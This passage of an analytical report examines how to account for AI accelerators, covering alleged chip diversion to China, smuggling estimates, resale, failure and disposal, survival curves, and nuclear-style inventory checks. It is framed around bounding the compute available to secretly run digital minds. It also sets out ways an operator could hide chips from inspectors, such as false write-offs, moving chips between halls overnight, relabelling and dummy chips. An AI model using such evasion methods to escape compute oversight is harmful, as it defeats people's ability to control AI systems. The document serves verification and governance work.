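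Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. It said these inspections had found no evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026 the Malaysian ministry replied that its visits were routine monitoring and did not clear anyone. By then it was checking with customs whether chips had left Malaysia.

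Singapore is investigating a possible shipper–receiver mismatch. Its authorities suspect servers that exporters declared for Malaysia went elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left Malaysia.

In late November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and its affiliates on a trade blacklist because of a significant risk that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. It did not present evidence that they had diverted any. On 1 December Huang answered questions from members of the House of Representatives under oath. According to the committee's summary, he said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny it. His prepared remarks said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. He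 also told the committee that he did not know how many accelerators Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

The number kept changing in any case, so a balance needs one closing date for both the purchases and the count. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in the eight months after July 2025, even though Nvidia says it had put the company on an internal block list by that summer. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* gives total purchases of $4.8 billion from June 2024 to February 2026, compared with Bloomberg's $4.6 billion to November 2025.

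Megaspeed announced in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs, but it did not disclose how many it owned. The inventory could settle the question of diversion if the firm matched the serial numbers it found with those the server makers had shipped. A new total alone would leave the dispute about the book inventory unresolved. On the public evidence, the number of diverted chips could be anywhere from zero to 50,000 or slightly more. Epoch AI uses a range of zero to 50,000 in its model.

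### Estimating the smuggling that nobody detected

Epoch AI's April 2026 study estimates how many chips smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. Because every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, the study makes one estimate from cases of diversion and another from the resale market. It counts only chips that entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

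The diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power, and no court has found diversion in either. Epoch AI treats their size as uncertain, assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China. It also reduces the total by about a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting.

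It then has to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. If journalists and police detect a quarter of the total, the total is four times what they have found. Epoch AI assumes a median detection rate of about 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent. (One of its notes gives the upper end as 60 per cent.)

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Adding three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases, then deducting a fifth of the sum, leaves about 153,000 H100e. This number is then divided by the detection rate.

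| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the assumed detection rates alone produce almost the whole spread. The number of chips Megaspeed may have diverted has less effect. In the simplified version, at a detection rate of 25 per cent, the total would be about 430,000 if Megaspeed diverted none and 790,000 if it diverted all 50,000 chips.

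Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI drew partly on figures for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent) for its estimate. It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often uncover earlier shipments. This reasoning is plausible for a company with invoices and shipping records, but less so for a small trader who relabels a few boxes and throws the paperwork away.

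The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each typically selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For 2024, multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

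Epoch AI raises the upper limit per seller for April to July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months. Epoch AI also assumes that reporters could find the dealers who handled about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, and scales up the total to account for the rest. The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

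Epoch AI's main estimate is a median of 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averages the results of the two methods, with more weight on diversion. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The combined interval is narrower than either of the others because a very high result from one method is usually averaged with a less extreme result from the other. The true uncertainty may be wider, because some brokers' deals appear in both sets of evidence and Epoch AI says reporters and investigators probably saw some of the same chips at both ends.

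### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

One of two earlier public estimates, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, place large orders directly with server makers and re-export some of the servers. The second route would be hard for an inspector to spot, because the remaining servers would be running where the company said they were.

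ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI lists the estimates alongside its own, and the cumulative figures in the middle column are Epoch's attempt to add CNAS's estimate for 2024 to ChinaTalk's for 2025.

| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
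| Both years, chips | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23 per cent higher by number of chips but 47 per cent higher in H100 equivalents (H100e), because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s.

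The estimates also share methods, so their agreement only modestly supports any of them. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number, and Epoch AI took its resale model and many of its ranges from CNAS. If reporters have systematically overcounted sellers, all three estimates are too high.

### Comparing customs records at both ends

Customs records offer a check that depends less on court cases and journalism. Malaysia and China should both record goods shipped from Malaysia to China, so a government can calculate a shipper–receiver difference for that trade as a whole. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

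Smuggling could produce such a gap because smugglers have a reason to misdeclare goods in Malaysia, where re-exports have needed a permit since July 2025, and less reason to do so in China. The Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with AI chips at Kuala Lumpur airport, which the sender had declared as electric components. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that officers had found 72 more in June, labelled "computer components". If such a shipment reached China and the importer declared it correctly, it would appear as servers in Chinese records but not in Malaysian ones.

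The gap also has innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination they know about. Manufacturers build many servers in Malaysia. TrendForce (2025), relaying a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Supermicro's new plant in Johor could ship up to 5,000 racks a month and that Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, also assembles racks there. If a dealer in Singapore bought ordinary Malaysian-made servers and sold them to China, Chinese customs could list them as Malaysian while Malaysia listed them as exports to Singapore.

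Valuation causes smaller differences. Import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values leave out. Even if these costs added 10 per cent, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become only $0.66 billion. Officials in the two countries may also classify the same goods differently, for example as complete servers in one and parts in the other. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may be left out of the ordinary export figures.

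The gap isn't a direct measure of smuggling, because differences in origin and classification could be large. If all $3.2 billion had been spent on smuggled servers at about $31,000 per chip, it would have bought roughly 100,000 chips. An analyst should not add these to Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e, because many could already appear in the court cases and press reports.

A sudden rise in trade is even weaker evidence. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But Malaysia was building data centres quickly, and the export category includes more than AI servers. To learn whether chips had gone missing, inspectors would have to subtract Malaysia's chip exports from its imports and compare the result with a count of the chips in its data centres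 and warehouses.

Individual trade documents are more precise but cover very little. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts.

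At the universities' average price of about $30,000, the 50 shipments would have held about 440 chips. Epoch AI's median for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 chips, more than a thousand times as many. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an understatement because it could count only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used the same kind of data and found six shipments worth $642,060. Neither dataset includes smuggled chips declared as other goods, such as toys.

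### The second-hand market

Chips can also drop out of the record through legal sales. Cloud companies may sell old accelerators to free up space and power for new ones. Lenders may take them from borrowers who default, and distributors may sell off surplus stock. Brokers buy these lots, test the boards and resell them to smaller firms, universities and individuals.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the size of this trade. Epoch AI's sales database counts each chip only once, however often it changes hands. If owners resold 2 per cent (an invented rate) of a stock of 20 million H100e each year, they would sell 400,000 H100e, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

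The best figures come from China's grey market for smuggled chips and may not resemble the legal trade elsewhere. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. CNAS calculated an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024 but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers might advertise the same chips, or a broker might list chips he hoped to obtain after finding a customer.

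Many of these deals are large enough to generate invoices. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, several traders in Shenzhen said customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. One trader showed reporters evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 chips worth $103 million. Nvidia and other American companies said they followed the export rules but could not control their whole distribution chain.

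A legal resale within one country may leave fewer records for an inspector than a sale across a border, because the chips never pass through customs. The seller has an invoice and perhaps a list of serial numbers, and the buyer has a receipt. The manufacturer may learn of the new owner if someone asks for a repair or a software licence. A broker who sells a mixed lot may record only "40 GPU boards". The serial number still identifies a board if the sticker survives, but an inspector can't use it to find the current owner unless every seller in between has kept a record.

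Suppose a cloud company sells 2,000 accelerators to brokers, and every accelerator is resold twice more. If nine out of ten sales leave a record that an inspector can obtain, the share that the inspector can trace through all three sales is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

The inspector can trace about 1,460 of the 2,000 accelerators to their current owners but not the other 540, even though none were stolen or smuggled. Tracing 99 per cent of them through three sales would require records of about 99.7 per cent of sales.

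Renting affects the register less because the chips stay where they are. Megaspeed, for example, rents Nvidia chips to the Chinese company Alibaba, and American rules allow Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China. The register still has the correct holder and location, but it doesn't show who is using the chip.

CNAS recommends that the US Commerce Department require owners to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled AI chips. This would cover second-hand as well as new sales, at least by honest owners subject to US law. CNAS also suggests using software to verify where chips are, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require buyers outside the United States to use such software. To make sellers report, a registry could hold the last recorded owner responsible for a chip until the buyer confirmed the purchase, as Shavit proposes for missing goods.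 This would work less well after a bankruptcy, when the last recorded owner may no longer exist and whoever bought its servers at auction may not know to report the purchase.

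## Failure, repair, recycling and disposal

An owner can also remove an accelerator from the accounts without selling it, by reporting that it has broken. The accounts treat the report as a removal, so a false report leaves MUF at zero. If a data centre writes off 500 chips as dead when only 400 are, and moves the other 100 to an undeclared building, its book inventory and its physical count both fall by 500.

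A false write-off is less risky for a cheat than a false sale or purchase, because there is often no other company whose records could contradict it. The IAEA calls entries such as discards and transfers to waste "MUF tuners", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If nobody verifies these entries, an operator can use them to set MUF to any convenient figure.

Nuclear material accounting is also weak for scrap and waste. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when closing a material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant, 4 per cent at a separate scrap store and 25 per cent at a separate waste store. Failed accelerators are easier to account for while they are intact, because inspectors can count them. Once they are shredded with other boards, they become a bulk material, as nuclear scrap and waste often are.

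### How often accelerators fail

Inspectors could more easily judge a claim that 500 chips have failed permanently if they knew how many normally do. Most public figures instead measure how often a fault stops a job running on thousands of chips at once.

The best-known early figure comes from Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026), a rate of about 17 a year for every 100 GPUs. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes 30 per cent of the interruptions to GPUs and the NVLink connections between them, and another 17 per cent to high-bandwidth memory. Together, these faults would account for about 8 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs.

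Many of those faults would not have permanently disabled a chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, separates "hardware-operable" failures, after which the job can resume on the same chips, from "fatal" ones, which require a reset, repair or replacement. For example, an uncorrectable memory error can end a program but leave the GPU able to run the next one. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. The remaining failures can't all be counted as permanent chip losses, since a "fatal" failure may need only a reset.

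Newer data show how much the causes can change. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 78 per cent of the interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs to hardware. Memory faults caused 155 interruptions (22.9 per cent), while faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause, caused 50 (7.4 per cent). The paper credits the improvement to fixes for specific faults and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". An isolated GPU is no longer used for the job, but it may work well enough for a less demanding owner.

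On another system, memory was the more reliable part. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, an AI system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs, and found that memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. Memory reliability may depend on the generation of chip. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 gigabytes.

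Cui also projects that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with GPU failures. A site that needed 10,000 working GPUs could therefore justify keeping 500 to 2,000 extra. Inspectors would have to count the spares as well, because an operator could record working chips as scrap and hide them among the spares.

According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month on its AI systems, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If each failure permanently removed a machine, IBM would lose between 22 and 46 per cent of its machines in a year. But repaired machines return to service and can fail again, so counting every failure as a removal would greatly overstate losses.

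The most useful records for a register come from Titan, an older American supercomputer, because they follow individual chips. Titan used more than 30,000 GPUs between 2012 and 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) describes a public dataset of their serial numbers, positions and failure times. According to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), two kinds of error could lead to a replacement, a memory error or a lost connection to the host processor.

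*SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of Titan's GPUs over nearly seven years. The first failure was a memory error in 3,093 of them and a lost connection in 1,127, together 22 per cent of the total. The rest had no recorded failure by the time their records ended. Lost connections were most common when the GPUs were about 3.5 years old, and memory errors peaked twice, once near that age. Titan's GPUs drew about a third as much power as an H100, so their failure rate may be a poor guide to today's chips.

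Titan had room for at most 19,200 GPUs at once, so more than 10,000 must have arrived as replacements. An inspector would want to know what happened to the GPUs that technicians removed.

### How long accelerators stay in use

Industry sources in China told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU needs repair after two to five years, depending on use and maintenance (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2025). This is compatible with Epoch AI's assumed lifespan of three to six years, since a repaired chip can run for several more years.

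Companies disagree about how long the hardware keeps its value. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of assuming lives that were too long, and estimated that this would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they last that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used.

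Both sides could be partly right, because they are arguing about economic life. A chip that earns too little to justify its electricity bill in a commercial data centre can still run software. Someone secretly running digital minds might accept the higher bill, especially if buying new chips would attract attention.

Depreciation can also cause a company to lose track of a working chip by accident. If a company depreciates a $25,000 accelerator evenly over three years, it deducts about $8,300 a year, and the book value reaches zero after the third year even if the chip still works. A company that deletes fully depreciated assets from its inventory would then delete the accelerator too. A register should therefore ignore the write-off and keep the chip listed until there is evidence about the chip itself.

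### What happens to a retired chip

An owner with a working but outdated accelerator will usually try the second-hand market first. If an accelerator is faulty and under warranty, which normally lasts three years, Nvidia usually replaces it, according to BNN Bloomberg. The replacement has its own identity, so the register should add the new chip and follow the old one back to Nvidia. If the old chip never arrives and somebody repairs it, one purchase will have led to two working accelerators. Replacements also bring in no revenue, so an estimate of chip numbers based on dividing Nvidia's revenue by its prices would miss them.

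Chips without a warranty may go to a repairer or a parts dealer. A board can fail because of a bad connector or power component while its processor still works. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found independent repair shops in China salvaging silicon from the failed boards of banned GPUs. If a shop moves a package to a new board, a register of packages would keep that package's entry open.

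Recyclers break boards up and recover the metals. Their receipts may record only the weight of a mixed load, which an inspector can't match to particular chips. Companies often insist on shredding old hard drives because they may hold customers' data. Data protection gives owners less reason to destroy accelerators, whose memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

General statistics on electronic waste are little help in tracking accelerators, which are far too light to show up in the figures. The *Global E-waste Monitor 2024*, from two United Nations bodies, UNITAR and the International Telecommunication Union, estimates that the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, with documented collection and recycling for only 22.3 per cent. If each accelerator board weighed 2 kilograms (an assumed weight), a million of them would make up about 0.003 per cent of that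 total. The recycling rate may also differ for accelerators, because the total includes fridges, toys and phones, and companies that own data centres probably keep better records than households.

Exporting discarded accelerators makes them harder to trace. The Global E-waste Monitor estimates that 5.1 million tonnes of electronic waste crossed borders in 2022, about 3.3 million of it in uncontrolled shipments from richer to poorer countries. Since January 2025 the Basel Convention, a treaty on the waste trade, has required the importing country's consent for all electronic waste. The United States has not ratified the treaty, and an exporter may be able to avoid the consent requirement by declaring the boards as used equipment for resale. Even when consent is sought, the importing country may not learn which chips are in the shipment or whether they work.

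### "Broken" chips that return to use

The clearest evidence that faulty accelerators are returned to service comes from China. BNN Bloomberg reports that about a dozen small companies there repair advanced Nvidia chips, mostly export-controlled H100s. One company in Shenzhen, which has repaired gaming cards for 15 years, began working on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month and tests them in a room with space for 256 servers. Another firm says it can handle up to 200 a month.

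At full capacity, those two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. That is about 2 per cent of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough, because some of the repaired chips may have arrived legally before the ban, and the other firms' capacity is unknown. The two firms also have a reason to exaggerate their capacity.

The repairs are in demand because they cost much less than a new GPU. The first firm charges the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, or 6 to 11 per cent of the average $25,000 price of a new H100. The second charges about 10 per cent of the original selling price. Nvidia also can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. It calls using such products without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but some owners evidently find them worth paying to repair.

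An honest write-off can become false if someone later repairs the accelerator. If a data centre in Europe scrapped 500 dead accelerators and a repairer fixed 200 of them, the data centre's report would have been accurate when it was filed, but 200 working accelerators would be missing from the register. The repair trade is legal in China, so its existence is not evidence that owners are filing false write-offs.

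Some chips that owners reject as faulty may need no repair. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, occurs every week or two in large training runs. A company training an expensive model has good reason to remove a chip that does this even rarely, but a buyer running smaller jobs might not notice the errors. Nobody knows how well a digital mind would tolerate them.

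### Estimating retirements with a survival curve

Industrial ecologists, who study how materials and products move through economies, have long had a similar problem with cars and household appliances. They often know how many a country bought each year but not how many it scrapped. They estimate the stock by multiplying each year's sales by the share that should have survived to the present:

stock in year t = sum over all earlier years c of (sales in year c × share surviving to age t − c)

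One common way to model survival is the Weibull curve, where a is the product's age in years:

share surviving = e^(−(a ÷ λ)^k)

λ sets the timescale, since about 63 per cent of the products have been retired by that age. With a higher k, the retirements happen closer together. The table follows 100,000 accelerators bought at the same time, with λ = 5 years and k = 3. These values are illustrative, but with them half of the accelerators would be retired after 4.4 years, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's range.

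| Age in years | Still in use | Retired during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,200 | 800 |
| 2 | 93,800 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 80,600 | 13,200 |
| 4 | 59,900 | 20,700 |
| 5 | 36,800 | 23,100 |
| 6 | 17,800 | 19,000 |
| 7 | 6,400 | 11,400 |

The same curve gives a rough estimate of worldwide retirements. Suppose that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 10.5 million were sold that year, 8 million in 2024 and 1.5 million before that. If owners bought these batches in mid-2025, mid-2024 and mid-2023 respectively, the curve implies that they would retire about 1.3 million H100e in 2026, or 6 per cent of the total. The percentage is low because most of the stock is new, and it would rise if sales stopped growing.

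A register could use such a model to decide which reports to examine first. If most operators wrote off 2 per cent of their one-year-old chips and one wrote off 12 per cent, inspectors would have good reason to visit that operator. It might have a cooling problem or be hiding chips.

The model can't show that any particular chip no longer works. If only 18,700 chips from this batch went out of use in the fourth year, the operator could secretly sell 2,000 working ones and still report the expected 20,700 retirements.

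Even an inflated total could be hard to challenge, because nobody knows the right curve. With λ at 4 instead of 5, only 36,800 of the 100,000 chips would still be in use after four years, while with λ at 6, 74,400 would be. Both curves have a median life within Epoch AI's range, so an operator could blame a difference of more than 37,000 chips on harder use or an earlier upgrade.

Collecting data from more chips would only partly reduce the uncertainty. If inspectors knew the exact chance of retirement and chips failed independently, the number retired in the fourth year would normally vary by only a few hundred. But conditions differ even within one building. *SSH-Net* found that GPUs on Titan were less likely to survive in the top section of a cabinet than in the bottom section. A curve based on one company's data centre may therefore be wrong for another's.

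### A million H100e a year without proof

Suppose owners write off 5 per cent of a stock of 20 million H100e each year, close to the 6 per cent in the rough calculation above. If nobody has to prove that the chips are dead,

20 million × 0.05 = 1 million H100e

leave the books unverified every year. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

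Most of the million H100e written off each year would probably be broken or in legal use elsewhere. If one write-off in ten were false, 100,000 H100e a year would be hidden. An inspector could not work out the true share from the accounts, which would look the same if it were one in a hundred or one in two. Anyone setting a firm upper limit on the number of secret digital minds would have to assume that the whole million still worked.

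The unverified total would also accumulate, reaching 3 million H100e after three years even if the stock had stayed at 20 million. Some of the hidden chips would really have failed by then, but inspectors could not confidently use the survival curve to subtract them, because a cheat would choose the healthiest chips to write off.

### Borrowing the nuclear rules for waste

The IAEA counts nuclear material as a "measured discard" only if it has been measured, or estimated from measurements, and then disposed of so that it is no longer suitable for nuclear use. A statement that the material has become useless is not enough. The equivalent for a chip would be to read its identity and then destroy it.

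The agency also has an intermediate category, "retained waste", for material that an operator considers unrecoverable for now but keeps in storage. This material leaves the inventory of its material balance area but remains under safeguards, and the operator can transfer it back if recovery becomes possible. A chip register could use a similar status for broken accelerators awaiting repair. If a technician repaired one, it would appear in the register as a change of status rather than as a new chip of unknown origin.

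Nuclear safeguards on material can end if the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, diluted until it is no longer usable, or made practicably irrecoverable. Only the third test would apply to a register of accelerators, because running software does not consume a chip and a chip can't be diluted. Shredded chips would pass this test, but a dead board in storage would not, because repairers might recover it.

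Accidental losses need another rule. After a fire in a data centre, inspectors might be able to count the burnt chip packages and close their entries in the register. If a ship sank with 2,000 accelerators, inspectors would have only the shipping records and perhaps an insurer's report. The register could list those chips as lost but unverified, and any estimate of the maximum number that could be in secret use would still include them.

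The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further than the retained-waste rule. It treats broken, defective and surplus AI chips as working until its technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. These chips would stay in the book inventory, and an operator who could not produce them at the next count would have a positive MUF.

The draft also forbids countries from destroying chips without oversight. The technical body would have to approve the method and would receive a certificate. Salvaging or reselling parts would require permission, so a repairer could no longer move a good package to a new board without it. The draft leaves the details to an annex that does not yet exist. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for verifying physical assets. Under that convention, countries have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most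 of them.

### What witnessed destruction would involve

Before destruction, an inspector would have to confirm that each item is the chip on the list. A completely dead board may be identifiable only by its printed label, so an operator could put a healthy accelerator's label on a dead one and keep the healthy one. Inspectors could make this riskier for the operator by checking the package's markings and sending a random sample to a laboratory that can open packages and examine the dies.

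An industrial shredder could destroy the chips. An H100's die is nearly 3 centimetres across, so cutting everything into pieces a few millimetres wide would leave no die intact. Inspectors would need to watch each item from identification to shredding, or seal the boxes in between. Otherwise, somebody could swap the chips after inspectors had read their identities, and the certificate would list chips that had not been destroyed.

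No public estimate of the cost seems to exist, but a simple calculation gives a rough figure. Suppose a team can identify and shred 200 packages a day, and that the staff, travel, machine and laboratory tests cost $5,000 a day, or $25 per package. At an average of about one H100e per package, checking a million H100e would take 5,000 team-days and cost $25 million. Twenty-five teams, each working 200 days, could do it in a year. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be $250 per package, a tenth or more of what the repair firm in Shenzhen charges to fix a GPU.

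The larger cost would be the value of the chips. If owners destroyed a million accelerators that they could have sold for $2,000 each, they would lose $2 billion. Destruction would also create more electronic waste and remove hardware that schools or hospitals could use. The draft treaty's rule does not require owners to destroy working chips, since they can keep them or transfer them with approval. Repair could also continue if the technical body authorised the reuse of parts. The register would need to track each faulty package to the repair shop and back.

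Small owners would need a cheaper arrangement. Sending a team to watch a university destroy two boards would cost far more than $25 a board. The university could instead send the boards in a sealed box to a collection centre, where inspectors would check the seal and the boards' identities before shredding them with thousands of others. The two boards would remain in the university's account until the centre confirmed receiving the box.

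## Checking the register against the chips themselves

A register of every purchase, sale and disposal gives a book inventory for each site. To close the balance, somebody also has to go to the site and determine the physical inventory, PE. Nuclear operators typically do this about once a year, and IAEA inspectors check the result.

### Taking the inventory

A count at a large data centre could follow much the same procedure:

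1. At an agreed hour, the operator stops moving accelerators into, out of and around the site. Any chips on a lorry at that moment stay under their last confirmed holder.
2. The operator gives the inspectors a list of every package on site, including spares and broken boards, with its identifiers and position. The inspectors don't reveal which chips they want to see until they have the list, so that the operator can't write it to fit the check.
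3. Both sides count the packages, rack by rack.
4. The inspectors pick entries from the list at random, find those chips and read their electronic identifiers.
5. They seal the storerooms and crates that they have finished with.

The freeze applies only to hardware, so the servers can keep working. A site with 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72 would have about 1,400 racks. Inspectors could count the racks in a day, but they would have to look inside to find empty trays. They would also need the fourth step to detect dummies like those in the alleged Supermicro case, because dummies look real from the outside.

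### Counting the same chips twice

Suppose a company lists 5,000 accelerators in each of two halls, A and B, but Hall B has only 4,500. Inspectors count 5,000 chips in Hall A on Monday. That night, staff drive 500 of them to Hall B, where the inspectors count 5,000 on Tuesday. The counts add up to the listed 10,000, so MUF is zero.

Reading the chips' electronic identifiers would expose the trick. One chip in ten at Hall B would have an identifier that the register places in Hall A, so inspectors who read 300 chips at Hall B would expect to find about 30 such mismatches. If the inspectors read only printed labels, staff could relabel the 500 chips overnight to avoid detection.

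Counting both halls at the same time, with one team in each, would prevent double counting even without identifiers. This is expensive for a company with dozens of sites, so a single team could instead count Hall A, seal it, count Hall B and then return to check the seals. A damaged or replaced seal shows that somebody has entered, although seals don't keep anyone out.

Seals work best on storerooms, because technicians have to open the racks in a working hall to deal with faults. At the rate Meta reported for GPU and memory faults while training Llama 3, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 22 such faults a day, though many would not require a technician to touch the hardware. Cameras can cover the doors and loading bays of these halls.

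Nuclear inspectors can often rely on cameras that take a picture every few minutes, because moving spent reactor fuel requires a crane and a heavy shielded container. One person can carry an accelerator board out in a bag, so cameras in a data centre would have to record continuously. A person or software would then have to compare the recordings with the technicians' repair logs.

### How many chips to check

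Inspectors don't have to read every identifier. Suppose that d of the N chips on a list are missing or false, and that inspectors check n entries at random. Each bad entry has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the check, so the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors will accept a chance β of missing them all, they need

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The table uses a list of 100,000 chips and a β of 0.05, which gives the inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad entry. The last column assumes two minutes per check.

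| Missing or false chips | Checks needed | Inspector-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 10 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 98 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 863 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 3,167 |

Sampling can therefore detect large losses with little work, but detecting small ones takes much more. If a digital mind needed 1,000 chips to run, ten hours of checks would probably reveal the loss of that many. If it needed only ten, the inspectors would have to check a quarter of the site.

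The same formula applies to a worldwide register. With 19 million packages on the list, about 5,700 random checks would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 10,000 were missing. For the same chance of detecting that 1,000 were missing, inspectors would need about 57,000 checks. The number of checks is manageable, but the chips would be spread across thousands of buildings in many countries, and each country would have to let the inspectors in.

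Visiting fewer buildings saves travel, but it can make a sample of the same size much less likely to reveal missing chips. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 buildings and the operator has emptied one of them. Three hundred checks drawn at random from the whole list would include about three in the empty building. If the inspectors instead chose ten buildings at random and checked 30 chips in each, they would have a 90 per cent chance of never visiting the empty one.

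The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a dummy chip. If a check recognises one only half the time, the inspectors need about twice as many checks. If they only read labels and every dummy has a convincing label, they will find none, however many chips they check.

Sampling from the register tests only the chips listed in it. The country in the earlier example that left 5,000 chips off its opening declaration would pass even if inspectors checked every entry. Inspectors can partly make up for this by also choosing chips from the racks and looking them up in the register. That would reveal unregistered chips in a declared building, but not those in a building the inspectors don't know about.

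### Checking identities remotely

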